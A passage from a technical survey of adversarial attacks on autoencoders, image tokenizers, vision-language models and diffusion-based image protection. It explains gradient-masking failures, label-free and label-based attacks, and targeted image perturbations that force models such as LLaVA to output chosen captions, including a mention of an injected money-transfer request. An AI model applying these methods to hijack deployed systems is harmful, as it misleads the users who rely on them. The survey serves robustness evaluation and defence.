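| CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

Lipschitz limits nearly tripled the ordinary error, while CIVET raised it by half and still gave a better guarantee. On digits with a budget of 0.3, however, the Lipschitz VAE had a slightly lower certified error than CIVET, 0.0486 compared with 0.0507. CIVET was also slow to train, taking 296 minutes on CIFAR-10 compared with 45 for standard training and 73 for the Lipschitz VAE.

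The true worst error should lie roughly between the stronger attack's result and the certified limit. For the Lipschitz VAE, that range is very narrow because Xu and colleagues analysed the trained network itself instead of relying on a general formula. For the VAE trained on attacked images, the range is 0.0173 to 0.0760, which is too wide to tell how robust the model is. The maximum damage attack missed this model's worst reconstruction, since it reached an error of only 0.0093, lower than the latent-space attack's result.

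*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, by Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), certifies the decoder of a system that sends images by radio. The disturbance acts on the transmitted code, not on the image. For the largest decoder, the certified average pixel error was at first above 1, the largest error possible, so the bound was useless. Penalising the Lipschitz constant cut the upper estimate of that constant from 215.6 to 25.5 and the certified error to 0.08 on the clearest channel. It also lowered image quality by 2.01 decibels, equivalent to about 59% more mean squared error.

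Over 300 transmissions of ten images on a real radio link, the worst error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. This confirms that the guarantee can hold on hardware, but ordinary radio noise is a much milder test than an attack. Noise can also often fall outside the certified region. In an example from Le and colleagues, the region extends three standard deviations along each of the code's 512 axes. Such a region contains the noise on any one axis 99.7% of the time, but on all 512 at once only about 25% of the time.

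These are small models. *Cert-LAS* (2026) works with text-to-image diffusion models, but it seeks to guarantee that a watermark survives changes to the model's weights. According to the paper, earlier methods are hard to transfer because they were designed for small classifiers, while diffusion models learn high-dimensional continuous distributions. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trains the VAEs used with diffusion models on attacked images and reports better robustness and image quality. This suggests that robustness need not reduce quality, but the paper measures the robustness gain against particular attacks and provides no guarantee.

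### What a guarantee without a target covers

A guarantee must hold for every permitted perturbation, so it sets an upper limit on the quantity that an unsupervised attack maximises. By the triangle inequality, as in the two-pixel model, it also limits how close a supervised attack with the same budget can get to any target. A guarantee about one target would not cover the others.

The guarantee's weakness is that it relies on pixel distance. With r = 8, up to 64 pixels of a digit image may go from black to white. Closing the gaps in a 3 to make an 8 might mean changing 30 pixels, a distance of about 5.5, so a model could meet the guarantee and still turn a 3 into an 8. Noise that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 has a distance of 8.4 and would violate the guarantee, though the digit might still be readable.

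Lowering r rules out more changes of meaning, but it also shrinks the guaranteed margin, and sampling noise limits how low r can go. To test for a change that matters, such as a different sum in a contract, an evaluator can run a supervised attack with a target image containing that change. Success proves that the change is possible, even if the change lies well within r.

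## Weak unsupervised attacks that make autoencoders look robust

An unsupervised attack gives the largest change its search found, so a small value can mean either that the model is robust or that the search went badly. In the CIFAR-10 results with certified limits, for example, the latent-space attack found worse reconstructions than the maximum damage attack did on the same model.

Weak attacks have often made classifiers look more robust than they were. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that seemed to work because they left the attacker without a usable gradient. Using attacks adapted to these defences, they broke six completely and one partially. Guidelines for better testing followed, but Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that 13 later defences also turned out to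 be less robust than claimed.

A gradient can become too small to use as it passes back through the network. *GRILL* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) argues that this happens unintentionally in autoencoders and has made some of them look harder to attack than they are. The paper's attack, also called GRILL, is the one that outperformed ordinary attacks against the Monte Carlo defence.

### How the gradient fades

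A layer's condition number is its greatest stretch divided by its smallest, where the stretches are the singular values of its Jacobian. The two-pixel encoder diag(3, 1) has a condition number of 3. A layer with the Jacobian diag(3, 0.003) has a condition number of 1,000 and is ill-conditioned. If an encoder's code is shorter than its image, its Jacobian always maps some directions to zero.

The attacker computes the gradient by starting with the direction that raises D at the output and multiplying it by each layer's transposed Jacobian, from the last layer to the first. The layer diag(3, 0.003) multiplies the second entry of the gradient by 0.003, and a few such layers in a row can shrink that entry to almost zero.

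A layer that shrinks the gradient on the backward pass also shrinks the perturbation by the same factor on the forward pass. So in a linear model, a weak gradient in some direction means that the attacker has little to gain there. False robustness can occur only in a nonlinear network, where the output can change little near the reference image but sharply a little farther away.

Suppose the first layer passes on two pixels unchanged. The second layer outputs 0.1 times the first pixel, and 10 times the amount by which the second pixel exceeds 0.5 (or zero if it doesn't). The reference input is (0, 0) and the L-infinity budget is 1. An output-space attack that starts at (0.01, 0.01) gets the gradient (0.1, 0), because the second output stays at zero when the second pixel changes slightly. The attack ends at (1, 0.01), where the output has changed by 0.1. The perturbation (1, 1) changes the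 output by 5, fifty times as much.

A small gradient is less of a problem, because Ramanaik and colleagues ran all their attacks with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. Such a search stops making progress when the gradient is exactly zero, when rounding errors drown it out, or when it has lost the component that points towards more damaging perturbations.

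*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) found that weak attacks made classifiers whose weights can only be −1 or 1 look robust. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 20 restarts cut the accuracy of an ordinary network to zero but left a binary one of the same design at 18%. Another binary network kept 59%. Perturbations built on an ordinary network fooled the binary one more often than perturbations built with its own gradients, which was one sign that this robustness was fake. When a classifier assigns almost all the probability to one class, the gradient of its loss is almost zero. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore multiplied the class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which leaves every prediction unchanged, and the attacks then succeeded almost every time.

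That remedy depends on the conversion into probabilities, a step autoencoders don't have. Restarts are also a limited safeguard, since using 20 starts instead of one lowered the first binary network's accuracy only from 27% to 18%.

### Multiplying the damage at the output by the changes inside

Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL with two ordinary attacks, a maximum damage attack and a latent-space attack without a target. GRILL also measures how far the perturbation moves the values inside the network. Let δ_out be the change in the reconstruction and δₖ the change in the output of layer k. For a network with n layers, GRILL solves

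maximise δ_out · S over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ δ, where S = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁.

By the product rule, its gradient is

∇(δ_out · S) = S · ∇δ_out + δ_out · ∇S.

If ∇δ_out vanishes because of a bad layer late in the network, the second term survives. The gradient of δ₁ passes through only one layer, that of δ₂ through two, and so on, so the gradients for layers before the bad one do not pass through it. The second term also vanishes if the perturbation has not yet changed the output at all, because δ_out is then zero.

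In the two-layer example, S is the length of the perturbation. At (0.01, 0.01), GRILL's gradient is about (0.0021, 0.0007), so the second pixel starts to rise. Once that pixel passes 0.5, the output responds strongly and the attack reaches (1, 1). From (0.01, −0.01), GRILL would push the second pixel to −1 without finding an effective perturbation, so it needs restarts too.

Maximising S alone, without the output term, would work equally well in that example. Whenever ∇δ_out is exactly zero, GRILL's gradient is ∇S times a number, so both attacks move in the same direction. The product helps when some gradient from the output gets through, because that gradient steers the search towards perturbations that change the picture.

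In the earlier two-pixel autoencoder, with encoder diag(3, 1) and decoder diag(0.1, 2), the only intermediate layer is the code, so maximising S is the latent-space attack, which changes the reconstruction by 0.3. GRILL's best perturbation, about (0.67, 0.74), changes it by 1.5, but the output-space attack reaches 2. This model has no gradient problem, so GRILL's product only steers the attack away from the largest change in the reconstruction. An attacker could avoid this by using GRILL to get past the flat region and then finishing with steps on δ_out alone.

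Multiplying δ_out by S also keeps their different scales from affecting how much each one counts. Dividing GRILL's gradient by δ_out · S gives ∇δ_out/δ_out + ∇S/S, so the output term and the inner-layer term each count by their percentage change. If the attacker added the two terms instead, an inner layer with numerically large values could outweigh the output. Such a layer can still outweigh the other layers within S.

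### Results on five autoencoders

Most of the measured results are for universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many images. Ramanaik and colleagues scored each attack on 2,000 images by the L2 change in the reconstruction. They tried three distances in the objectives (L2, Wasserstein and cosine) and compared GRILL with the strongest ordinary attack.

Four of the five models appeared earlier: the β-VAE, the VAE with a total correlation penalty (TC-VAE), NVAE, and the autoencoder with a diffusion-based decoder (DiffAE). The fifth, a masked autoencoder (MAE), learns by filling in hidden parts of photographs. The table shows the extra damage GRILL causes, first on the plain models and then with the Monte Carlo defence running while the attacker optimised against it.

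| Model | Ill-conditioned layers | Extra damage, no defence | Extra damage, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Mild | About none | Up to 78% |
| MAE | Mild | About none | None |
| TC-VAE | Mild | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| DiffAE | Severe in the encoder's last layer | 14–16% | Up to 15% |
| NVAE | Severe in many layers | 38–57% | Up to 102% |

On the undefended NVAE, the ordinary attack therefore caused 64% to 72% of the damage that GRILL did. With the defence, this share fell to as little as half. On DiffAE, it was about 87% in both settings. These shares are the best available estimate of how much earlier attacks overstated robustness, but the real overstatement could be larger because GRILL may also have missed worse perturbations.

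For NVAE and DiffAE, however, the only ordinary attack was the latent-space one. Decoding is slow in both models, so Ramanaik and colleagues ran everything on the encoder alone, and GRILL presumably used the encoder's final output in place of the reconstruction. A latent-space attack can do little damage to the picture even when its search works perfectly, as in the two-pixel autoencoder. Nobody tried an ordinary attack on the reconstruction for these two models, which have the worst layers, so some of GRILL's lead there may come from the baseline's poor objective rather than from a lost gradient.

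The results across models fit the explanation only loosely. NVAE has the most ill-conditioned layers and gained the most, but TC-VAE gained nearly as much as DiffAE without any extreme condition numbers. Ramanaik and colleagues take this as a sign that GRILL does more than repair gradients. They also computed the condition numbers from the layers' weights, without the activation functions, but in the two-layer example it was the activation function that flattened the output.

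The gradient measurements are more direct evidence. On NVAE and DiffAE, the entries of the ordinary attack's gradient stayed close to zero throughout the search, while GRILL's were larger and more spread out. The larger size proves little, because multiplying two distances changes the gradient's scale anyway. But GRILL's gradients also had lower kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate the rest and is unaffected by rescaling. The ordinary gradient therefore seems to have carried almost no signal for most pixels.

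On the β-VAE, GRILL had an advantage only when the defence was on. Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that the defence, which works on the latent codes, weakens ordinary attacks more because GRILL still gets a signal from earlier layers. Comparing attacks only on undefended models can therefore miss a weakness that an attack has only against a defence. On MAE, GRILL showed no gain, which they attribute to the defence being less effective on a model whose codes are not random.

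Maximising S alone, without δ_out, did less damage than the full GRILL attack on both DiffAE and NVAE, and the gap was especially large on NVAE. This comparison is fairer than the one with the latent-space attack because both versions use the inner layers. On NVAE, the damage also grew as the share of intermediate layers in S rose from 30% to 100%, and giving less weight to the ill-conditioned layers strengthened the attack further.

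The results for attacks made on one image at a time are only pictures, without scores. On NVAE, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, GRILL's perturbations were hard to see, but the reconstructed faces lost their identity or came out in garish colours. Ordinary latent-space attacks with the same budget often had no noticeable effect. DiffAE's reconstructions became deformed at a budget of 0.08, while the universal attacks on it had used 0.21 to 0.30. Single-image attacks are expected to need a smaller budget, because a perturbation made for one face does not have to work on any other.

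### Early results on models that describe pictures

Ramanaik and colleagues also tried GRILL on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, which give text answers to questions about pictures. For these models, the attack uses the scores for possible next words in place of the reconstruction. On 300 images, they used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to compare Gemma 3's answers before and after each attack. GRILL changed the meaning more than five existing attacks did. For Qwen 2.5, which takes more compute to run, they show only examples.

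GRILL's lead over output-space attacks depends on the perturbation budget. In one example, Gemma 3 described a red fishing boat at sunset before any attack. With a budget of 0.01, one version of GRILL made it describe a 1967 Ford Mustang, while it still described the boat under the output-space attacks. With a budget of 0.02, an output-space attack made it describe a Lego pirate ship. Ramanaik and colleagues confirm that ordinary attacks catch up at larger budgets, so a weak search matters most when an evaluator wants to find the smallest harmful perturbation.

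### Whether a target would have exposed the failure

A supervised attack sends its gradient through the same layers, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose the target image in the two-layer example is (0, 1), which the model maps to (0, 5). At the reference, a small change to either pixel brings the output no closer to (0, 5), so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it started, with an output 5 away from the target's. The unsupervised attack on this model produced a change of only 0.1, which looks like robustness. The supervised attack's failure is easier to suspect because the output got no closer to the target's.

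Here a miss means that the search failed, because the target image lies within the budget and the attacker could have matched it exactly. Normally the target is a quite different picture, far outside the budget. A miss may then mean either that the search failed or that no permitted perturbation reaches the target, and the remaining distance doesn't show which.

Pintor and colleagues check whether a failed attack on a classifier is due to a poor search by rerunning it with no limit on the perturbation. If the attack still fails, the search is at fault, since some image is certain to succeed. For a supervised attack on an autoencoder, that image is the target. Unsupervised attacks allow a rougher version of the test. With no limit, the attacker could replace the reference with any image, so the attack should change the reconstruction at least as much as replacing the reference with any test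 image would. Passing either test does not prove that the search works when the perturbation limit is small.

An evaluator can check the search at the perturbation budget of interest by using a target known to be reachable within that budget. One candidate is the altered image found by a stronger attack such as GRILL. If a supervised attack starting from the same reference image cannot reproduce the altered image's reconstruction, the search has failed, however robust the model is. Ramanaik and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so nobody yet knows how often supervised attacks on NVAE or DiffAE would fail this check.

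Some faults in an attack can be detected without a target. Pintor and colleagues flag an attack as unfinished if its last ten steps produced more than 1% of the total improvement. They also found that the PGD code in four widely used software libraries returned the last perturbation it tried, even when an earlier one had worked. An unsupervised attack with that fault can find a very damaging perturbation but return a later, harmless one.

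## Attacks with and without labels on image tokenizers

An image tokenizer encodes a picture as a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook, so other models can process it the way a language model processes text. An image generator produces such a sequence, and the tokenizer's decoder turns it into a picture. A multimodal language model takes the sequence together with a question and answers in words.

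Because one tokenizer can serve many tasks, an attacker can either disturb the tokens without regard to their use or use the labels of one task to attack the whole system. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried both, and some models looked much more robust under one attack than under the other.

### Why the tokens have no useful gradient

TiTok, one of the tokenizers they attacked, turns an image into 128 embeddings, each a list of 64 numbers. It then replaces every embedding with the nearest of the 8,192 entries in its codebook, a step called quantisation. The result is 128 tokens, each the index of a codebook entry.

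Suppose an embedding is a single number and the codebook contains 0, 1 and 5. Every embedding below 0.5 becomes 0, and every embedding between 0.5 and 3 becomes 1. A slight change to the image might move an embedding from 0.3 to 0.31, which doesn't change the token. The gradient of the token is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at 0.5, where the token jumps. The indices are also arbitrary labels, so entries 7 and 8 need not be more alike than entries 7 and 4,000.

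*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* describes discrete tokens as invariant under small perturbations and adds them to an image classifier for that reason. In the example, the token stays the same under any change that keeps the embedding below 0.5, so an attacker looks for a change that moves it to 0.5 or above.

### Attacking the embeddings before quantisation

Bhagwatkar and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking the embeddings before quantisation. If hᵢ(x) is the i-th embedding of image x, their attack solves

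maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(xᵣ + e) − hᵢ(xᵣ)‖₂² over all e with ‖e‖ₚ ≤ δ.

This unsupervised latent-space attack needs only the encoder. It was run with Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and keeps the best perturbation it has found. The budgets are in L-infinity, so a budget of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

An attacker can also get a gradient through the quantisation with a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss from the quantised values but treats quantisation as the identity function on the backward pass. The loss is then a poor measure of the attack's progress. In the example, moving the embedding from 0.3 to 0.49 brings it close to the boundary, but the quantised value is still 0, so the loss does not change.

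Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked FuseLIP, a family of models that represent pictures and text together using TiTok's tokens, measuring the altered image either before or after quantisation. At 4/255, FuseLIP still classified 38% to 42% of images correctly when they measured before quantisation, and 47% to 51% when they measured after.

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of an attack's damage. On 500 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, even the attacks that failed to fool FuseLIP changed an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens, almost as many as the successful attacks did. This may be because many codebook entries are close substitutes for one another.

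### What labels add against ordinary tokenizers

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built classifiers on three tokenizers, TiTok, FlexTok and UniTok, to find out how much an attacker gains from labels. They used 500 images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The label-based attack raised the loss of the whole classifier, while the label-free attack only moved the embeddings. Both attacks ran for 100 steps of APGD.

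At larger budgets, the label-free attack did about as much damage as the label-based one in most cases, but at small budgets it did less. A plausible reason is that moving the embeddings very far in almost any direction ruins the information the classifier uses. With a small budget, the attacker has to concentrate on the directions that affect the classifier's decision, and only the label-based loss identifies them.

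FuseLIP fits this pattern less well. At 4/255, the label-free attack left about 38% of its Imagenette predictions correct, whereas AutoAttack, a standard set of label-based attacks, left none correct.

A label-based attack was also much more effective against a language model that uses UniTok to answer questions about photographs. The model answered 73.2% of the questions in the VQAv2 dataset correctly without an attack, 38.1% under the label-free attack at 4/255, and 8.5% under a label-based attack. Under the label-free attack at 16/255, it still answered 30.6% correctly.

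The language model can probably guess many answers without seeing the picture. A label-free attack can remove the information in the picture but cannot steer the model away from a correct guess. The label-based attack steers the model towards wrong answers, and one of its stages tries to make it answer "maybe".

### Training an encoder without labels

The same label-free attack can serve as a training method. This method extends the work on CLIP in *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024). CLIP is an encoder that places images and their descriptions in a shared space, and many multimodal language models use it to process images.

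For a tokenizer, the training solves

minimise over θ the average over images x of: max over ‖e‖ₚ ≤ δ of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ^θ(x + e) − hᵢ^orig(x)‖₂²,

where θ stands for the parameters of the encoder in training and "orig" marks an untouched copy of the original encoder. For each image, the inner search finds a damaging perturbation. The training step then pulls the altered image's embeddings back towards those that the original encoder gives the unaltered image.

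The formula uses no labels, so it works with any collection of images. The codebook stays fixed and the embeddings of ordinary images stay close to their old values, so the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the models that depend on it.

Schlarmann and colleagues compared their method with TeCoA, an earlier one that trains CLIP with ImageNet's class labels. The table gives classification accuracy for encoders trained at 4/255. The last two columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

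| Encoder | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other datasets, no attack | Other datasets, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0% | 73.1% | 0% |
| Trained with labels | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| Trained without labels | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Training with labels gave a clear advantage on the dataset the labels came from. On the other datasets, the encoder trained without labels was equally robust and lost less of its ordinary accuracy.

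Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a starker version of this with TiTok. When they trained the whole classifier with labels, it kept 79.4% accuracy on Imagenette under attack at 2/255. But when they put the resulting tokenizer into FuseLIP and tested it on two image-retrieval tasks, accuracy without an attack was only 15% and 32%. With label-free training, it was between 58% and 65%, depending on the task and model size.

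They interpret the drop as overfitting to the training task. Part of it may occur simply because the label-based training also changed the codebook, and the rest of FuseLIP had been trained with the old one. The label-free method was also faster, taking 1.17 seconds per training image compared with 2.56 for the label-based method.

Being able to train on any images has not yet clearly improved robustness. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also trained TiTok on CC3M, a web image dataset almost three times the size of ImageNet, and report slightly better results in their main comparison. However, the ImageNet figures in that comparison match those in their appendix for a smaller TiTok, while the CC3M figures match those for a larger one.

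Average accuracy over four tasks at 4/255 was slightly higher with ImageNet than with CC3M at both model sizes. The smaller model scored 33.2% with ImageNet and 31.3% with CC3M, and the larger one scored 38.3% and 37.8%.

### One model, 62.5% or 10.5%

The choice of attack matters most when testing models trained this way. The table gives UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet with a test budget of 4/255. The label-free attack ran for 100 steps of APGD. The label-based attack was AutoAttack on the whole classifier, with straight-through gradients.

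| Training budget | No attack | Label-free attack | Label-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original UniTok | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 62.5% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 53.0% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 44.2% | 23.6% |

The label-free attack barely affected the model trained at 4/255, but the label-based attack made it wrong on nearly nine in ten images. Among the four trained models, it ranks best under the label-free attack and worst under the label-based one.

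The two attacks may not have used the same images. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list the same unattacked accuracies for both tests but don't say how many ImageNet images either one used. In the last three rows, accuracy is two to three points higher under the label-free attack than with no attack, which suggests that the attacked images were a different sample from the unattacked ones. A sampling difference of that size can't explain a 52-point gap.

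The labels may not explain the whole gap, because AutoAttack is also a stronger search. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports an image encoder that scored 60.1% under 10 steps of PGD and 8.4% under 200, so the number of steps alone can produce a gap of the same size. Running 100 steps of APGD on the classifier's loss, with the same images, would show how much the labels contribute.

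Another reason to distrust the label-free score is that the model was trained against the same attack, and the token counts suggest how this can mislead. The label-free attack at 4/255 changed an average of 0.0 of the 128 tokens on ImageNet pictures when run against the larger TiTok trained at 8/255. At the same budget, AutoAttack cut the accuracy of FuseLIP with this tokenizer from 89.6% to 48.8% on Imagenette. FuseLIP receives the picture only as tokens, so AutoAttack must have changed some of them.

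So perturbations that changed tokens existed within the budget, at least for the Imagenette pictures, and the label-free attack seems to have missed them. Its search may have stalled, or it may have moved the embeddings far without crossing any boundary between codebook entries. An evaluator could check which happened by measuring how far AutoAttack's perturbations move the embeddings. If they cause a larger shift than the label-free attack did, the label-free search failed at its own objective.

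### Matching the tokens of a target image

An attacker can also make a language model describe a chosen target image by matching the input image's embeddings to the target's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call this an "unsupervised targeted" attack because it has a target but uses no labels. The attacker doesn't need the language model, which has far more parameters than the tokenizer.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran this attack for 2,000 steps at 4/255 against the language model that uses UniTok. In one example, the model gave a still life of fruit a caption about a sleeping dog, the subject of the target image. With a UniTok trained at 8/255, the caption still described fruit. They show a few such examples but give no success rates.

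If the attacker has the language model, the target can be a sentence instead of an image. The attack then raises the probability that the model outputs exactly that sentence. The sentence can be one that would not normally describe any picture, such as a request to transfer money to a given account.

The target-image attack and a label-based attack can produce the same wrong label but very different reconstructions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on UniTok with 100 steps at 8/255. When they matched a target image, the classifier mislabelled both the altered image and its reconstruction, which took on features of the target. When they instead aimed for a target class through the classifier's loss, the classifier mislabelled the altered image, but the reconstruction still looked like the original and was labelled correctly.

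Kos and colleagues found something similar in 2017, when their classifier labelled every altered digit a 4 but the decoder never produced an image of one. A label-based attack only has to move the code as far as the classifier's decision boundary, which may barely change the decoder's output. Matching the target's embeddings changes the input to both the classifier and the decoder.

A defender could therefore reconstruct a suspicious image and check whether its label changes back. This check would have caught the label-based attack in these examples but not the one with a target image.

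The attack without a target fooled the classifiers about equally well with TiTok and FlexTok, but TiTok's reconstructions were badly distorted, while the subjects of FlexTok's were still recognisable. Classification accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

### Image attacks on vision-language models

Making a model produce a chosen description takes much more searching than making its normal description worse. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked the captioning model OpenFlamingo with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. They scored untargeted attacks with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions. The model scored about 84 without an attack, while randomly shuffled captions score about 3.

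| Steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

An evaluator who stopped after 10 steps would have concluded that nobody could make the model write a chosen sentence. Both attacks optimize the probability of a given caption, so they need the whole model.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoders of four models. They ran an untargeted attack and a targeted one, which used a randomly chosen target image. Both attacks compared embeddings by squared distance and ran for 50 steps on 1,000 images. Because the model, distance and budget were the same for both, this is a more direct comparison than the experiments on VAEs.

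Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeded if the new description differed in meaning from the old one, and a targeted attack succeeded if the new description matched the target image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, and the larger was 0.2, or 51/255.

| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
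|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.7% | 97.5% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision | 99.8% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The two attacks' success rates are not directly comparable, because any wrong description counts as success for the untargeted attack, while the targeted attack has to produce one specific meaning. Still, running only the targeted attack would have made Phi-3.5-Vision look robust, when the untargeted attack changed its description in at least 93% of cases.

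Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust to targeted attacks. But the attack's success rate did not rise when the perturbation budget quadrupled from 0.05 to 0.20, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does. This could mean that 50 steps were too few; the target-image attack on UniTok used 2,000.

Robust CLIP encoders have made it much harder to force a model to produce a chosen caption. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA, another vision-language model, produce six chosen sentences on 25 pictures each, using 10,000 steps at 4/255. The attack succeeded every time with the original CLIP and never with the encoder trained without labels at 4/255.

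That protection weakens at larger budgets. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against the same kind of encoder. The encoder's average CIDEr score was 13.0 under their strongest untargeted attack at that budget and 39.0 under a single, weaker attack.

An encoder of the same size, adversarially trained on a huge set of captioned images, scored 41.6 under the strongest attack. Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's original embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. Label-free training avoids retraining the language model by staying close to those embeddings, so it may lose some robustness as a result.

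They also tried adversarial training on LLaVA itself, with the correct answers as labels. With the original CLIP encoder, this cut the captioning score on unattacked images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strongest attack still reduced performance to zero. With the robust encoder held fixed, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.9% to 30.2%.

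## Protecting pictures from image-generator fine-tuning

In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants to harm somebody who relies on a model. Artists and photo owners use the same methods to defend themselves. Before publishing a picture, the owner adds a small perturbation meant to stop an image generator from learning the style of the painting or the face in the photograph. The owner is therefore the attacker, and the original picture is the reference image.

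The owner has to compute the perturbation using a model that exists today. Whether the perturbation works depends on what a model produces later, after someone trains it on the perturbed pictures or uses it to edit one.

### How an image generator learns a face

A latent diffusion model adds a denoising network to an autoencoder. Training mixes a picture's latent code z with Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

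The number ᾱ_t falls as the step t rises, so later steps contain more noise. The network receives z_t, t and a text prompt, and predicts the noise ε. Training minimises the denoising error, which is the squared difference between the prediction and ε. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the result.

Fine-tuning continues this training on a few new pictures. In DreamBooth, a popular method, the prompt is something like "a photo of sks person", and the rare string "sks" comes to stand for the person in the pictures. LoRA needs less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Textual inversion changes no weights and only learns a new entry for the model's vocabulary. All three usually leave the autoencoder unchanged.

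Editing tools such as SDEdit need no training. They add some noise to the encoded version of an existing picture, and the model turns the result into a variation of that picture.

### Raising the error or choosing its pattern

The untargeted objective makes the picture hard to denoise. Writing ε_θ for the network and z_t(x) for the noisy code of a picture x, the owner solves

maximise the average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(z_t(xᵣ + e), t) − ε‖₂² over all e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ δ.

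This is an unsupervised attack in which f(x) is the picture's denoising error and D is the plain difference between two errors. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this attack to protect paintings. Its method, AdvDM, estimates the average denoising error by sampling.

Zheng, Liang and Wu (2023), in *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization*, object that a picture the model finds unlikely need not look bad. Their method, Attacking with Consistent Errors (ACE), aims at a bad picture directly:

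minimise the average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(z_t(xᵣ + e), t) − T‖₂² over all e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ δ.

T is the latent code of a target image covered in a dense, high-contrast pattern, and the owner uses the same T for every picture they protect. ACE is an unusual supervised attack because it pulls the network's noise prediction towards T, rather than towards what the network would predict if it received the target image.

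A variant, ACE+, adds the supervised latent-space attack as a term, α‖z(xᵣ + e) − T‖₂², with α = 100. Zheng and colleagues added it mainly to counter editing tools like SDEdit, which start from the picture's latent code.

### Three earlier protections with targets

Zheng and colleagues write that all existing protections used untargeted attacks. That was true of AdvDM, but PhotoGuard, Glaze and Mist all had targets.

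*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces PhotoGuard, which protects pictures against editing. Its encoder attack matches the picture's code to that of a plain grey image. Its diffusion attack matches the final edited picture to a target image, which requires computing gradients through the denoising steps. Even a 40-gigabyte graphics card could not hold the whole process, so Salman and colleagues used only a few steps.

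In one example, someone edits a photograph of two men with the prompt "Two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the result has flaws, but the men still wear wedding suits. After the diffusion attack, the suits are gone too. Across 60 edits, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of images, was measured from edits of the original pictures. It was 83 for edits of the same pictures with random noise added, 131 with the encoder attack and 168 with the diffusion attack.

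*Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that protects an artist's style. The tool makes a copy of the painting in another style, such as Van Gogh's, then perturbs the original until its features resemble those of the copy. The two pictures show the same scene, so the perturbation mostly changes features related to style. Glaze limits the perturbation by a measure of visible difference instead of L-infinity. Artists in a survey rated the protection successful about 94% of the time for four working artists whose styles Stable Diffusion had learned to imitate, compared with 5% for unprotected work.

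*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) offers an untargeted mode, a targeted mode and a mix of the two. Liang and Wu are also two of ACE's three authors, and the extra term in ACE+ comes from Mist's targeted mode. *Mist* compares the three modes on Van Gogh's paintings with a perturbation budget of 17/255. The table gives the FID between the generated pictures and the paintings, so higher values mean better protection.

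| Mist mode | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 238 | 274 |
| Untargeted | 466 | 376 |
| Targeted | 419 | 393 |
| Both, with weight 10,000 on the untargeted part | 371 | 445 |

The untargeted mode did better when the model's weights stayed fixed, and the targeted mode did slightly better when DreamBooth changed them. Liang and Wu suggest that fine-tuning can undo an attack on the denoising network but doesn't change the encoder, which therefore still produces a misleading code. The DreamBooth gap is small for an FID based on 50 generated images. The modes also attack different parts of the model, so the use of a target may not explain the difference.

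### Where targets lost

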